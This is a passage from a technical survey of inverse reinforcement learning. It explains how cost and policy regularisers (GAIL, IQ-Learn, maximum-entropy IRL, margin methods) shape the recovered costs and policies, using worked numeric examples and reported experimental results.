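L(μ,c) = −H(μ) − ψ(c) + Σ (μ − μ_E) c,

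in which one player chooses μ to make L small and the other chooses c to make it large.

1. L is convex in μ and concave in c, and the occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set. The order of play therefore makes no difference, and min max L equals max min L.
2. IRL finds the best cost for a player who has to choose c first. Call it c̃. Minimising ψ* − H finds the best policy for a player who has to choose μ first. Call its occupancy measure μ_A. Because the order makes no difference, the two choices form a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing their choice alone. In particular, μ_A minimises L(μ,c̃).
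3. Planning with c̃ also minimises L(μ,c̃), because the remaining terms of L do not depend on μ.
4. Negative entropy is strictly convex in μ, so L(μ,c̃) has only one minimiser. The two policies are therefore the same.

Only the last step needs entropy, because without it several policies can be optimal under c̃, and a planner may return one that does not minimise ψ*.

At the saddle point, the cost c̃ also maximises Σ (μ_A − μ_E)c − ψ(c). If the apprentice matches the expert exactly, the sum is zero for every c, so c̃ minimises ψ. When ψ has a single minimiser, this is the same cost the method would have returned with no demonstrations. The method can therefore return a different cost only if the apprentice and expert differ at least slightly.

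### Exact matching

If ψ is constant, all costs are equally plausible. Its conjugate is then constant when μ = μ_E and infinite otherwise, so the apprentice has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon interpret the recovered costs as the dual variables of these matching constraints, one for each state-action pair.

Suppose the expert in the three-action example takes the actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Planning with entropy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−c), so the costs (0, 2.42, 3.81) reproduce these probabilities. If the expert never took action 3, c₃ would have to be infinite to reproduce its behaviour exactly.

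Exact matching is harmful when there are few demonstrations. Suppose a robot has 10,000 state-action pairs. Four recordings of 50 steps each cover at most 200 of them. A policy that matches the recordings exactly would never use the rest, although the expert may just not have needed them in those recordings. If transitions are random, the recorded shares may also violate the balance condition, and then no policy can match them.

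### Restricting the class of costs

An indicator regulariser is zero for costs in a chosen class C and infinite for all others. Its conjugate is the largest amount by which the apprentice's expected cost exceeds the expert's under any cost in C. Apprenticeship learning usually minimises this excess, and using the indicator regulariser gives the same objective with an entropy term added.

The cost class C determines what the apprentice has to match. If C consists of weighted sums of known features, with weight vectors of Euclidean norm at most one, the largest excess cost is the Euclidean distance between the apprentice's and the expert's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces this distance. If C is the convex hull of some basis costs, the objective is the one Kamoutsi and colleagues minimise.

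The apprentice incurs no penalty for departing from the expert in ways that leave the cost unchanged under every member of C. Let C be the convex hull of (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and let the expert always take action 1. Actions 1 and 3 cost the same under every member of C, so an apprentice that always takes action 3 has no excess cost. With entropy in the objective, the apprentice divides its time equally between actions 1 and 3. If action 3 is dangerous and the expert was avoiding it, no member of C can reflect this by giving action 3 a higher cost than action 1. Ho and Ermon explain such failures by noting that the procedure has to encode the expert's behaviour as a member of C, and the policy cannot recover information lost in that encoding.

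A class of costs can also be defined without features. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists two examples. If every cost must lie between −K and K, the conjugate is K times the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, or 2K times their total variation distance. If the cost may change by at most K per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the conjugate is K times the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one occupancy measure into the other. This second constraint therefore gives small departures from the expert a small penalty, such as when a robot stops a centimetre from where the expert stopped. Total variation does not take into account how close the two positions are.

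### A classifier as the cost

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost without demanding an exact match. Theirs is infinite unless the cost is negative everywhere, and otherwise equals the expert's average of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c).

The function g is lowest at c = −0.69 and grows without limit as c approaches zero, so the regulariser heavily penalises costs close to zero on the expert's state-action pairs.

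To find the conjugate, write D(s,a) = e^c(s,a), which lies between 0 and 1. The terms in μ_E c cancel, leaving the largest value over D of

Σ μ log D + Σ μ_E log(1 − D).

This is the objective for training a classifier to tell the apprentice's state-action pairs from the expert's, with D as the estimated probability that a pair came from the apprentice. The best classifier is D = μ/(μ + μ_E). Substituting it into the objective gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus a constant, where the divergence is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of μ and μ_E from their average. In the three-action example, an apprentice that takes action 2 one time in ten has a divergence of 0.07 from an expert that always takes action 1. An apprentice that always takes action 2 has a divergence of 1.39, the maximum. The divergence stays finite even for behaviour the expert never showed.

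The resulting algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy against the cost log D. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using recordings of about 50 steps. Scores are the negative of total cost, so higher is better. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure run, GAIL reached a mean score of 10,201 with 80 recordings, against 9,575 for the expert. Matching feature totals scored 5,093, and behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, scored 1,397.

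Methods that used the restricted classes did worst on Ant, a four-legged walker. With four recordings, feature matching scored −2,053 and the convex-hull method −5,744, while random actions scored −70 and GAIL 3,187. The true cost was outside the classes, and an apprentice can do well on every cost in a class but very badly on the true one. Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on a reaching task with four recordings, scoring −11 to GAIL's −67.

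These results concern the policy. When GAIL succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than D = ½, so the cost is −0.69 on every state-action pair that the apprentice and expert visit and carries no information about what the expert cares about.

### Squared penalties

GAIL has to train a policy and a classifier against each other, which can be unstable. Garg and colleagues replaced the pair with a single function Q(s,a), the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, with entropy counted as a saving. Q determines the policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to e^(−Q). It also determines the cost, through

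c(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the corresponding total from state s′. A search over Q alone therefore covers both. Garg and colleagues also note that a strongly convex ψ, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, makes the cost at the saddle point unique as well as the policy.

The main regulariser is k times the expert's average of c². For a given apprentice, the maximising cost is (μ − μ_E)/(2kμ_E), and the conjugate is 1/(4k) times the chi-squared divergence Σ (μ − μ_E)²/μ_E. The penalty does not depend on the costs of state-action pairs that the expert never visits, so the maximisation can raise those costs without limit, and the divergence is infinite for any apprentice that visits such pairs. In theory, this regulariser therefore has the same defect as exact matching when there are few demonstrations.

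IQ-Learn did well with very little data. Garg and colleagues report that it scored 5,227 on a humanoid task using a single demonstration, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, pointed out that the implementation for continuous control did not use the regulariser in the theory. It averaged c² over the apprentice's behaviour as well as the expert's. With equal weights, the maximising cost becomes

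c = (μ − μ_E) / (k(μ + μ_E)),

which always lies between −1/k and 1/k. The apprentice now minimises a chi-squared divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and apprentice. This divergence is bounded, because the mixture gives some weight to everything the apprentice does.

Completing the square shows that the same objective fits c to a target of −1/k on the expert's samples and 1/k on the apprentice's, so the weight k sets the scale of the recovered cost. The targets also matter when an episode can end early. IQ-Learn assigned zero cost to everything after the end, which can make ending an episode look better or worse than it should. Al-Hafez and colleagues built a small task where a moving point had to reach a goal without entering a surrounding area that ended the episode. IQ-Learn reached the goal consistently only after they assigned the target cost to every step after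 the end.

Averaging over the apprentice's behaviour complicates the theorem because it makes ψ depend on the policy. Planning with c alone then no longer solves the policy player's problem, and the correct cost for planning is c − (k/2)c². Al-Hafez and colleagues trained an additional function to account for the difference. In their experiments, this function had little effect, whereas fixing the targets improved performance considerably.

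*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) adjusts the targets during training to follow the current costs. Its penalty is k times the sum of the cost's average squared distance from one target over the expert's behaviour and its average squared distance from another over the apprentice's. The maximising cost is a weighted average of the two targets plus (μ − μ_E)/(2k(μ + μ_E)), so it stays within 1/(2k) of the range between them. When apprentice and expert match, the targets coincide and the cost is again constant.

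In an earlier version of the paper, Karimi and Ebadzadeh compared these choices on Ant with three demonstrations. Moving both targets gave the most robust results. Moving only the expert's target worked better than moving only the apprentice's. Neither of these two variants consistently reached the expert's level, and both got worse over time.

The published experiments cover six tasks with three or ten demonstrations. Only RIZE solved the humanoid task. IQ-Learn's failure on it is hard to reconcile with the near-expert score that Garg and colleagues obtained from one demonstration, since Karimi and Ebadzadeh ran the original code. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the regulariser, because RIZE estimates the whole distribution of future rewards rather than only its mean. Without this feature, RIZE also fell short of the expert on the humanoid task. Karimi and Ebadzadeh add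 that IQ-Learn's proof of convergence does not cover the squared penalty used in practice, and they leave a proof for their own method to future work.

The table collects the regularisers and the distances they induce, with m for the average of μ and μ_E:

| Cost regulariser ψ(c) | What the apprentice minimises, apart from entropy | Cost at the saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 if μ = μ_E, infinite otherwise | Prices of the matching constraints |
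| 0 if c is in C, infinite otherwise | Largest excess cost under any c in C | A worst-case member of C |
| 0 if −K ≤ c ≤ K, infinite otherwise | 2K × total variation | K where μ > μ_E, −K where μ < μ_E |
| 0 if c changes by at most K per unit distance, infinite otherwise | K × Wasserstein distance | A worst-case smooth cost |
| Expert's average of g(c), with c < 0 | Jensen-Shannon divergence, minus a constant | log(μ/(μ + μ_E)) |
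| k × expert's average of c² | Chi-squared from μ to μ_E, divided by 4k | (μ − μ_E)/(2kμ_E) |
| k × average of c² under m | Chi-squared from μ_E to m, divided by k | (μ − μ_E)/(2km) |
| α Σ (c − ĉ)² | Σ (μ − μ_E)ĉ + Σ (μ − μ_E)²/(4α) | ĉ + (μ − μ_E)/(2α) |

Some of these regularisers are prior assumptions only in a loose sense. The adversarial regulariser and the squared penalties of IQ-Learn and LS-IQ average over observed behaviour, so nobody could specify them before seeing the demonstrations. Their designers chose them for the distances they induce. The regulariser in the last row is instead based on a belief about the cost.

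### A prior cost as a penalty on departing from the expert

The regulariser α Σ (c − ĉ)² is the one in Junca and Leiva's relaxed projection problem. To find its conjugate, write x for μ − μ_E and maximise

Σ xc − α Σ (c − ĉ)²

over c. Setting the derivative for each entry to zero gives x − 2α(c − ĉ) = 0, so c = ĉ + x/(2α). Substituting this back gives

ψ*(x) = Σ xĉ + Σ x²/(4α).

The expert's total cost under ĉ does not depend on the apprentice. Without entropy, and as long as no limit on the size of c binds, the apprentice policy therefore minimises

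Σ μĉ + (1/(4α)) Σ (μ − μ_E)².

The first term is the apprentice's total cost under the prior cost ĉ, and the second penalises departures from the expert's behaviour. The apprentice therefore plans with ĉ while staying close to the expert, and α sets how close. As α increases, the penalty weakens, and the policy moves from imitating the expert towards being optimal under ĉ.

Limits on the cost make the penalty for large mismatches grow linearly instead of quadratically. This happens once a cost entry reaches its limit, which is −1 or 1 for Junca and Leiva. As α approaches zero, every entry with a mismatch reaches its limit, and the objective becomes the sum of absolute differences, as in the table's third row with K = 1.

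The penalty sums squared differences in occupancy, so it weakens as the expert's time is spread more thinly. Suppose that 100 separate copies of the three-action problem are equally likely starting points, and the agent always stays in the copy where it starts. Each occupancy is then 100 times smaller, so each squared difference is 10,000 times smaller. Summed over the 100 copies, the penalty is 100 times smaller, while the average cost under ĉ is unchanged. To get the same policy, α has to be 100 times smaller. The chi-squared divergence does not have this problem, because it divides each squared difference by the expert's occupancy.

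A small difference in discounted time can also correspond to a large difference in action probabilities. In the corridor example, ĉ assigned 0.44 to waiting, 1 to walking and 0.58 to the dock, and the expert walked at once. If the apprentice spends a share w of its discounted time waiting, its cost under ĉ is 0.622 − 0.182w and the penalty is 1.82w²/(4α). Their sum is smallest at w = 0.2α. With α = 1, the apprentice spends a fifth of its discounted time waiting, but to do so it has to wait with probability 0.71 at every step in the corridor, where the expert never waits.

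### A policy that changes while the cost stays the same

In the three-action example with ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) and an expert that always takes action 1, suppose the apprentice takes action 2 with probability q and action 1 otherwise. Its cost under ĉ is 0.6 − 0.4q. The squared distance from the expert is 2q², so the objective is

0.6 − 0.4q + q²/(2α).

The minimum is at q = 0.4α, until q reaches 1 at α = 2.5. The recovered cost is ĉ + (μ − μ_E)/(2α), or

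(0.6 − q/(2α), 0.2 + q/(2α), 0.5).

With q = 0.4α, the correction q/(2α) is 0.2 for every α, so the cost is (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). Action 3 has a higher cost than the other two, which confirms that the apprentice should leave it out.

| α | Recovered cost | Probability of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.04 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | 1 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.5) | 1 |

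As α rises from 0.1 to 2.5, the apprentice goes from almost always copying the expert to never copying it, while the recovered cost stays the same. Above 2.5, the policy cannot change any further, and only the cost changes.

The cost can stay fixed because actions 1 and 2 tie under it. Every mixture of the two has a cost of 0.4, so α determines which mixture is chosen, through the penalty. Junca and Leiva's guarantee that the apprentice does at least as well as the expert under the recovered cost doesn't distinguish between the mixtures either, because their costs are equal.

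Under other costs, the mixtures differ a great deal. If ĉ is correct, the expert makes a mistake at every step, and the apprentice with α = 1 lowers the average cost by 0.16. If the true cost is (0, 1, 1), the same apprentice raises the average cost by 0.4.

Adding entropy to the apprentice's objective breaks the tie. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the recovered cost is about (0.38, 0.42, 0.5) at α = 0.1 and (0.398, 0.402, 0.5) at α = 1. Planning with either cost and the same entropy weight gives a unique policy, which takes action 2 about 4% of the time for α = 0.1 and 40% for α = 1. The two costs differ by at most 0.02 in any entry, so a small error in estimating the cost could produce a large change in the policy.

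## Entropy and other regularisers placed on the policy

The phrase "regularised IRL" has two meanings. So far it has meant adding a cost regulariser. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it for adding a policy regulariser, which is a term in the agent's own objective. The expert then minimises the expected discounted sum of

c(s,a) + Ω(π(·|s)),

where Ω is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities in state s. The usual choice is Ω = −λH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy and λ sets how much extra cost the agent accepts in exchange for more random behaviour. A cost regulariser expresses a belief about which costs are plausible, and a policy regulariser expresses a belief about how the expert turns a cost into behaviour. Ho and Ermon's procedure has one of each, ψ and H, while Jeon and colleagues use only the second.

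A policy regulariser removes the trivial solutions. Under a constant cost, every policy is optimal for an agent with no regulariser, but an agent with an entropy term picks the most random policy, which in the three-action example takes each action a third of the time. The constant cost therefore fits only an expert that acts uniformly at random. More generally, a strongly convex regulariser gives every cost exactly one optimal policy.

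### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced entropy into IRL to resolve an ambiguity in feature matching. Many distributions over paths match the expert's average feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond what is needed to match the totals. In a deterministic environment, each path's probability under this distribution is proportional to e^(−cost of the path), where the cost is a weighted sum of the features. Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and a path that costs 1 more is about 2.7 times less likely.

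The weights that match the feature totals also maximise the probability of the demonstrated paths. A learner can find them by raising the cost weight of any feature that appears more in the model's paths than in the expert's, and lowering the weight of any that appears less. In a deterministic environment this fitting problem is convex.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for the fastest route. The test measures only how well the learned costs predict routes, because there were no true costs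 to compare them with.

### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. They present this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that when randomness has a larger effect, the approximation makes the modelled agent seek risk, because a path with a low enough cost gets a high probability even if it depends on unlikely transitions.

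Suppose an agent must choose between a certain cost of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of costing 0 or 10. The certain option has weight e^(−1) = 0.37, and the gamble has weight ½ + ½e^(−10) = 0.50. The formula therefore predicts that the agent gambles 58% of the time, although the gamble costs 5 on average.

The remedy is to maximise causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices given what it knows at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. The resulting policy follows from three equations:

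Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

Φ(s) = −λ log Σₐ e^(−Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = e^(−(Q(s,a) − Φ(s))/λ)

Here Φ(s) is the lowest total discounted cost from state s, with entropy counted as a reduction in cost, and Q(s,a) is the corresponding total if the agent takes action a first. The second equation is a smooth version of the minimum over actions, and approaches the ordinary minimum as λ goes to zero. With λ = 1, this agent takes the gamble 1.8% of the time. A learner that already knew the other two costs and applied the path formula to this agent's behaviour would infer that the lucky outcome costs about 4.3 instead of 0. In deterministic environments the two versions of the method agree.

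Economists use the same model with a different explanation for the randomness. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each action's cost includes a random shock that only the agent sees, and the agent always takes the lowest-cost action. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, this agent behaves exactly like one that seeks entropy with λ = 1. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether an expert's variability comes from a taste for randomness or from costs the observer cannot see.

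### The feasible set in closed form

Taking logarithms in the third equation and substituting for Q gives

c(s,a) = −λ log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if the expert takes every action with positive probability, the feasible costs are exactly those of this form, where Φ can be any function of the state. To show that any Φ works, we substitute the formula into the first equation, which gives Q(s,a) = Φ(s) − λ log π(a|s). The second equation then returns Φ, because the probabilities sum to one, and the third returns the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend such results to infinite state and action spaces.

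The formula is the same as the earlier one for a perfectly optimal expert, except that −λ log π(a|s) replaces the gap g(s,a). Previously, the gaps could be chosen freely for actions the expert did not take, but now the expert's policy determines all of them. With λ = 1, an action the expert takes half the time has a gap of 0.69, and one it takes one time in a hundred has a gap of 4.6.

Suppose the expert in the three-action example takes the actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the expert were exactly optimal, all three actions would have to cost the same. With an entropy regulariser and λ = 1, the feasible costs are (0.69, 1.20, 1.61) plus any constant, so actions 2 and 3 cost 0.51 and 0.92 more than action 1, respectively.

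Behaviour now also determines the scale of the cost, provided λ is known. The agent takes action 1 in 58% of cases under (0, 1, 1) and almost always under (0, 10, 10). λ must be known because multiplying both it and the cost by ten leaves behaviour unchanged.

### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in the cost the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, the cost has nk entries. The policy gives k − 1 independent numbers in each state, since its probabilities sum to one, so n numbers remain free. These are the values of Φ, and they correspond to potential shaping, which no policy regulariser of this kind can remove.

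Suppose γ = 0.9, λ = 1, and at each step the robot in the corridor walks to its dock with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. Setting Φ to zero gives costs of 2.30 for waiting, 0.11 for walking and 0 for the dock. Costs of 2.55 for either action in the corridor and 0 for the dock fit the same behaviour. The first set mainly penalises waiting, whereas the second penalises being in the corridor, so the robot walks in order to leave.

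Under both costs, the discounted sum of costs is 22.9 higher for waiting for ever than for walking at once. The behaviour determines only this difference here. Choosing Φ = 0 amounts to assuming that the expert is short-sighted, as Cao and colleagues point out, because it attributes the whole appeal of an action to its immediate cost.

More demonstrations make the estimated gaps more accurate but do not determine Φ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study tasks of fixed length whose costs are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n for n demonstrations, whereas earlier bounds on the expert's excess cost fell only as 1/√n. They scale the squared error in each direction by the curvature of the fitting objective. This curvature is zero in any direction that leaves behaviour unchanged, so the guarantee does not cover the part of the cost that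 shaping can alter.

### The least-squares cost

A cost regulariser can choose Φ. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, pick the smallest feasible cost, which means they choose Φ to minimise

Σ ρ(s,a) [ −λ log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) ]².

The weights ρ are the long-run, undiscounted shares of time the expert spends on each state-action pair. The selection rule is the smallest-norm rule, which always returned the zero cost when the expert was exactly optimal. Here the zero cost is feasible only if the expert chooses uniformly at random, so the rule returns an informative cost for any other expert.

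The squared objective also has a single minimum, because two different functions Φ never give the same cost. This follows from Belomestny and colleagues' result that the root mean square of the shaping term under ρ is always at least (1 − γ) times that of Φ.

In the example with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Φ only adds a constant. If all three actions count equally, the smallest cost is the one with zero mean, (−0.48, 0.04, 0.44). Weighting the actions by how often the expert takes them gives (−0.34, 0.17, 0.58). In the corridor, equal weights give 1.26 for waiting, −0.13 for walking and −1.13 for the dock, so being at the dock now appears rewarding. The robot's behaviour gives no reason to prefer this cost to the two earlier ones.

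Belomestny and colleagues estimate the cost in two steps. They fit a policy to a record of N consecutive state-action pairs by penalised maximum likelihood, then put the policy's logarithm into the formula and find the smallest cost. The second step is a projection and cannot enlarge an error, so the accuracy depends on the first step. If the expert's policy belongs to a class with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error falls roughly as 1/N.

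For experts whose Q is only known to be smooth, with β derivatives over a d-dimensional state space, the squared error falls as

N^(−2β/(2β+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 2 and d = 4, halving it takes about four times as much data. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate, even one that knows the shaping term in advance.

These rates measure the distance to the least-squares cost, which may be far from the true one. If the robot's true cost penalises the corridor, the estimate still converges to a cost that rewards being at the dock. The rates also assume that the second step uses the exact transition law and long-run frequencies. If it estimates both from the record, the bound has further error terms, one with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9.

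Other rules can be used to select a cost from the same set, including penalties that favour sparse or low-rank costs. Economists often assume they know the cost of one action in each state. Kang notes that in a well-known model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. Setting c₁ = 0 in the three-action example gives costs of (0, 0.51, 0.92).

A prior cost also works, but it has less influence than it did for an optimal expert. Projecting ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) onto the feasible set gives (−0.04, 0.47, 0.87). The prior sets the average level, but its ranking of action 2 as lowest-cost has no effect.

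### Other policy regularisers

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the closed form to any policy regulariser that is strongly convex and differentiable, and finds that the ambiguity stays the same but the recovered cost changes.

Jeon and colleagues give a formula for one such cost that uses only Ω and its gradient. Under this cost, the agent's objective equals the discounted sum of the Bregman divergences between its policy and the expert's. This divergence is the amount by which Ω at one policy exceeds the tangent to Ω at the other. It is zero only when the two policies agree, so copying the expert is the unique optimum. For entropy, the cost is −λ log π(a|s) and the divergence is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

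The algorithm trains a classifier, as GAIL does, but computes the classifier's output from the difference between a candidate cost and the closed-form cost of the current apprentice. When the apprentice matches the expert, this difference is zero, so the candidate equals the expert's closed-form cost, whereas GAIL's cost becomes constant.

Jeon and colleagues focus on Tsallis entropy, k(1 − Σ π(a|s)^q)/(q − 1), which approaches ordinary entropy times k as q approaches 1. With q = 2 and k = ½, the gaps in cost between actions equal the differences in their probabilities, so probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) put the second and third actions 0.2 and 0.3 above the first. An agent with this regulariser can also give an action zero probability. The expert's behaviour then sets only a lower limit on that action's cost, so more than one number per state remains undetermined.

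*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers relative entropy, which penalises departures from a reference policy instead of from uniform choice. This can reverse the order of the inferred costs. If the reference policy takes action 1 80% of the time and the expert takes it only half the time, action 1 must have the highest cost.

The table shows the cost each assumption gives for the same observed probabilities, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with the constant chosen to make the mean zero.

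| Assumed policy regulariser | Recovered cost | Policy under a constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | Any |
| Entropy, λ = 1 | (−0.48, 0.04, 0.44) | Uniform |
| Entropy, λ = 10 | (−4.76, 0.35, 4.41) | Uniform |
| Tsallis entropy, q = 2, k = ½ | (−0.17, 0.03, 0.13) | Uniform |
| Relative entropy to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), λ = 1 | (0.91, −0.66, −0.25) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |

Every row fits the data perfectly, so the fit cannot show which assumption is right. The extra information about costs comes from the expert's randomness, and it is correct only if the expert is random in the assumed way.

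Some experts do not fit any of these regularisers. Suppose three actions have true costs of 0, 0.01 and 7, and the expert takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the three at random. It then takes action 1 93% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL with λ = 1 assigns actions 2 and 3 the same cost, 3.33 more than action 1, although action 2 is almost as good as action 1 and action 3 is far worse.

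## Margins and normalisations that rule out trivial costs

An entropy term rules out constant costs, but only if the expert takes every action some of the time. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner assumes that it is exactly optimal, constant costs again fit the behaviour. Researchers can exclude them with a margin rule, which means looking for a cost that makes the expert's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, or with a normalisation, which adds an equation that trivial costs cannot satisfy. Both methods also favour some of the remaining costs over others.

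### The gap to the next-best action

The oldest margin rule comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell wanted a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best one, but also small rewards, because small rewards tend to give simpler explanations. The slack g(s,a) measures this gap when u is the expert's own value function. It is the extra discounted cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the expert. The rule maximises

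Σₛ (smallest g(s,a) among the actions the expert does not take in s) − α Σ |c(s,a)|,

subject to g(s,a) ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ c(s,a) ≤ 1. Ng and Russell write λ for the regularisation weight α, and their costs depend only on the state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the problem and note that it extends readily to costs that also depend on the action.

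In the three-action example, where the expert always takes action 1, the gap is the smaller of c₂ and c₃, minus c₁. Lowering c₁ by 0.1 widens the gap by 0.1 and adds 0.1α to the penalty, which is worthwhile if α is below 1. Widening the gap by the same amount without changing c₁ requires raising both c₂ and c₃ by 0.1. This adds 0.2α to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if α is below 0.5.

| α | Chosen cost | Gap |
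|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (−1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Above 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The selected costs jump as α changes because the gap and the penalty both grow in proportion to the costs, so each entry is best set either to zero or to its limit. With the same demonstrations, actions 2 and 3 each have cost 1 at α = 0.49 and cost 0 at α = 0.51. Above α = 1, the rule selects the trivial cost it was meant to exclude.

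The lower threshold depends on how many actions the model contains. With eleven actions, widening the gap by penalising the alternatives means raising ten costs, which is worthwhile only if α is below 0.1. If the three-action model gains eight useless actions and α stays at 0.3, the recovered cost stops penalising the alternatives and only rewards action 1.

In the corridor, where the robot walks to its dock at once and γ = 0.9, the gap between waiting and walking is

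c(wait) − 0.1 c(walk) − 0.9 c(dock).

Each coefficient is the change in discounted visits when the robot waits once before walking, and its absolute value is the α at which that entry drops to zero. When α is below 0.1, the rule penalises waiting and rewards walking and being at the dock. Between 0.1 and 0.9, walking has zero cost, but the other two entries remain. Between 0.9 and 1, only the penalty on waiting remains. The first two costs suggest that the robot likes its dock, while the third suggests only that it dislikes waiting.

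The margin also adds an assumption about the actions that the expert avoids. If the true cost is (0, 0.01, 7) and α is below 0.5, the rule returns (−1, 1, 1), so action 2 appears much worse than action 1 and exactly as bad as action 3. The limit on the costs determines their scale, so a limit of 100 would give (−100, 100, 100). Zhu and colleagues point out that changing the limit does not affect which entries are nonzero, so users can pick any positive number.

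### Choosing the weight just below the critical value

Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a critical weight at or above which the zero cost is optimal. This critical weight is the fastest rate at which the sum of the gaps can grow per unit of total absolute cost, starting from the zero cost. In the three-action example, lowering c₁ achieves this rate, which is 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest searching for a weight just below the critical value, which gives the simplest nonzero cost.

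This choice puts the answer close to a point where the best cost changes abruptly. At α = 0.99, the cost (−1, 0, 0) scores 0.01 and the zero cost scores 0, so a small error in the model of the environment could reverse their order. The problem is convex, however, so a solver can find the best cost without getting stuck in a local optimum. Zhu and colleagues consider this important for psychology and neuroscience, where later experiments may depend on a recovered cost that other researchers can reproduce.

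They tested the rule on a 16-by-16 grid, giving it the complete optimal policy. The computation took 1.65 seconds, and the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where a random reward would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so in the other 6% the two actions should be tied, apart from rounding errors. Ties can occur because the rule maximises the sum of the gaps, so a large gap in one state can offset a gap of zero in another.

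The rule can also return the zero cost when the expert is inconsistent. If the expert in the three-action example sometimes takes each of the three actions, the constraints require all three costs to be equal. There is then no gap to widen, so any positive α selects (0, 0, 0). Zhu and colleagues consider an agent that pursues one subgoal after another, so its actions conflict when the recording is taken as a whole. They split the recording where the subgoal changes and fit a separate cost to each part, requiring optimality only among the states the agent visits in that part. In their example, an agent chases a target that moves whenever the agent reaches it, and they gave the method the times of these moves.

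### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) made two changes that prevent the sudden return to zero. They penalised the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values, and they let demonstrations violate the margin with a penalty. They wanted to teach a mobile robot to plan routes from examples, with the cost of each location given by a weighted sum of features such as slope or vegetation.

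The required margin varies with a loss, which measures how much an alternative route differs from the demonstrated one. It can, for instance, count the locations that the planner visits and the teacher did not. In terms of costs, the method minimises

(α/2) · (sum of squared weights) + (cost of the demonstrated route) − (lowest value of cost minus loss over all routes),

with the last two terms averaged over the demonstrations. Each step of the algorithm runs an ordinary route planner on the cost minus the loss, which makes bad routes look better than they are. It then lowers the cost of features that the demonstration uses more than the planned route does, and raises the cost of features that it uses less. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes LEARCH, a later extension to costs that are nonlinear in the features.

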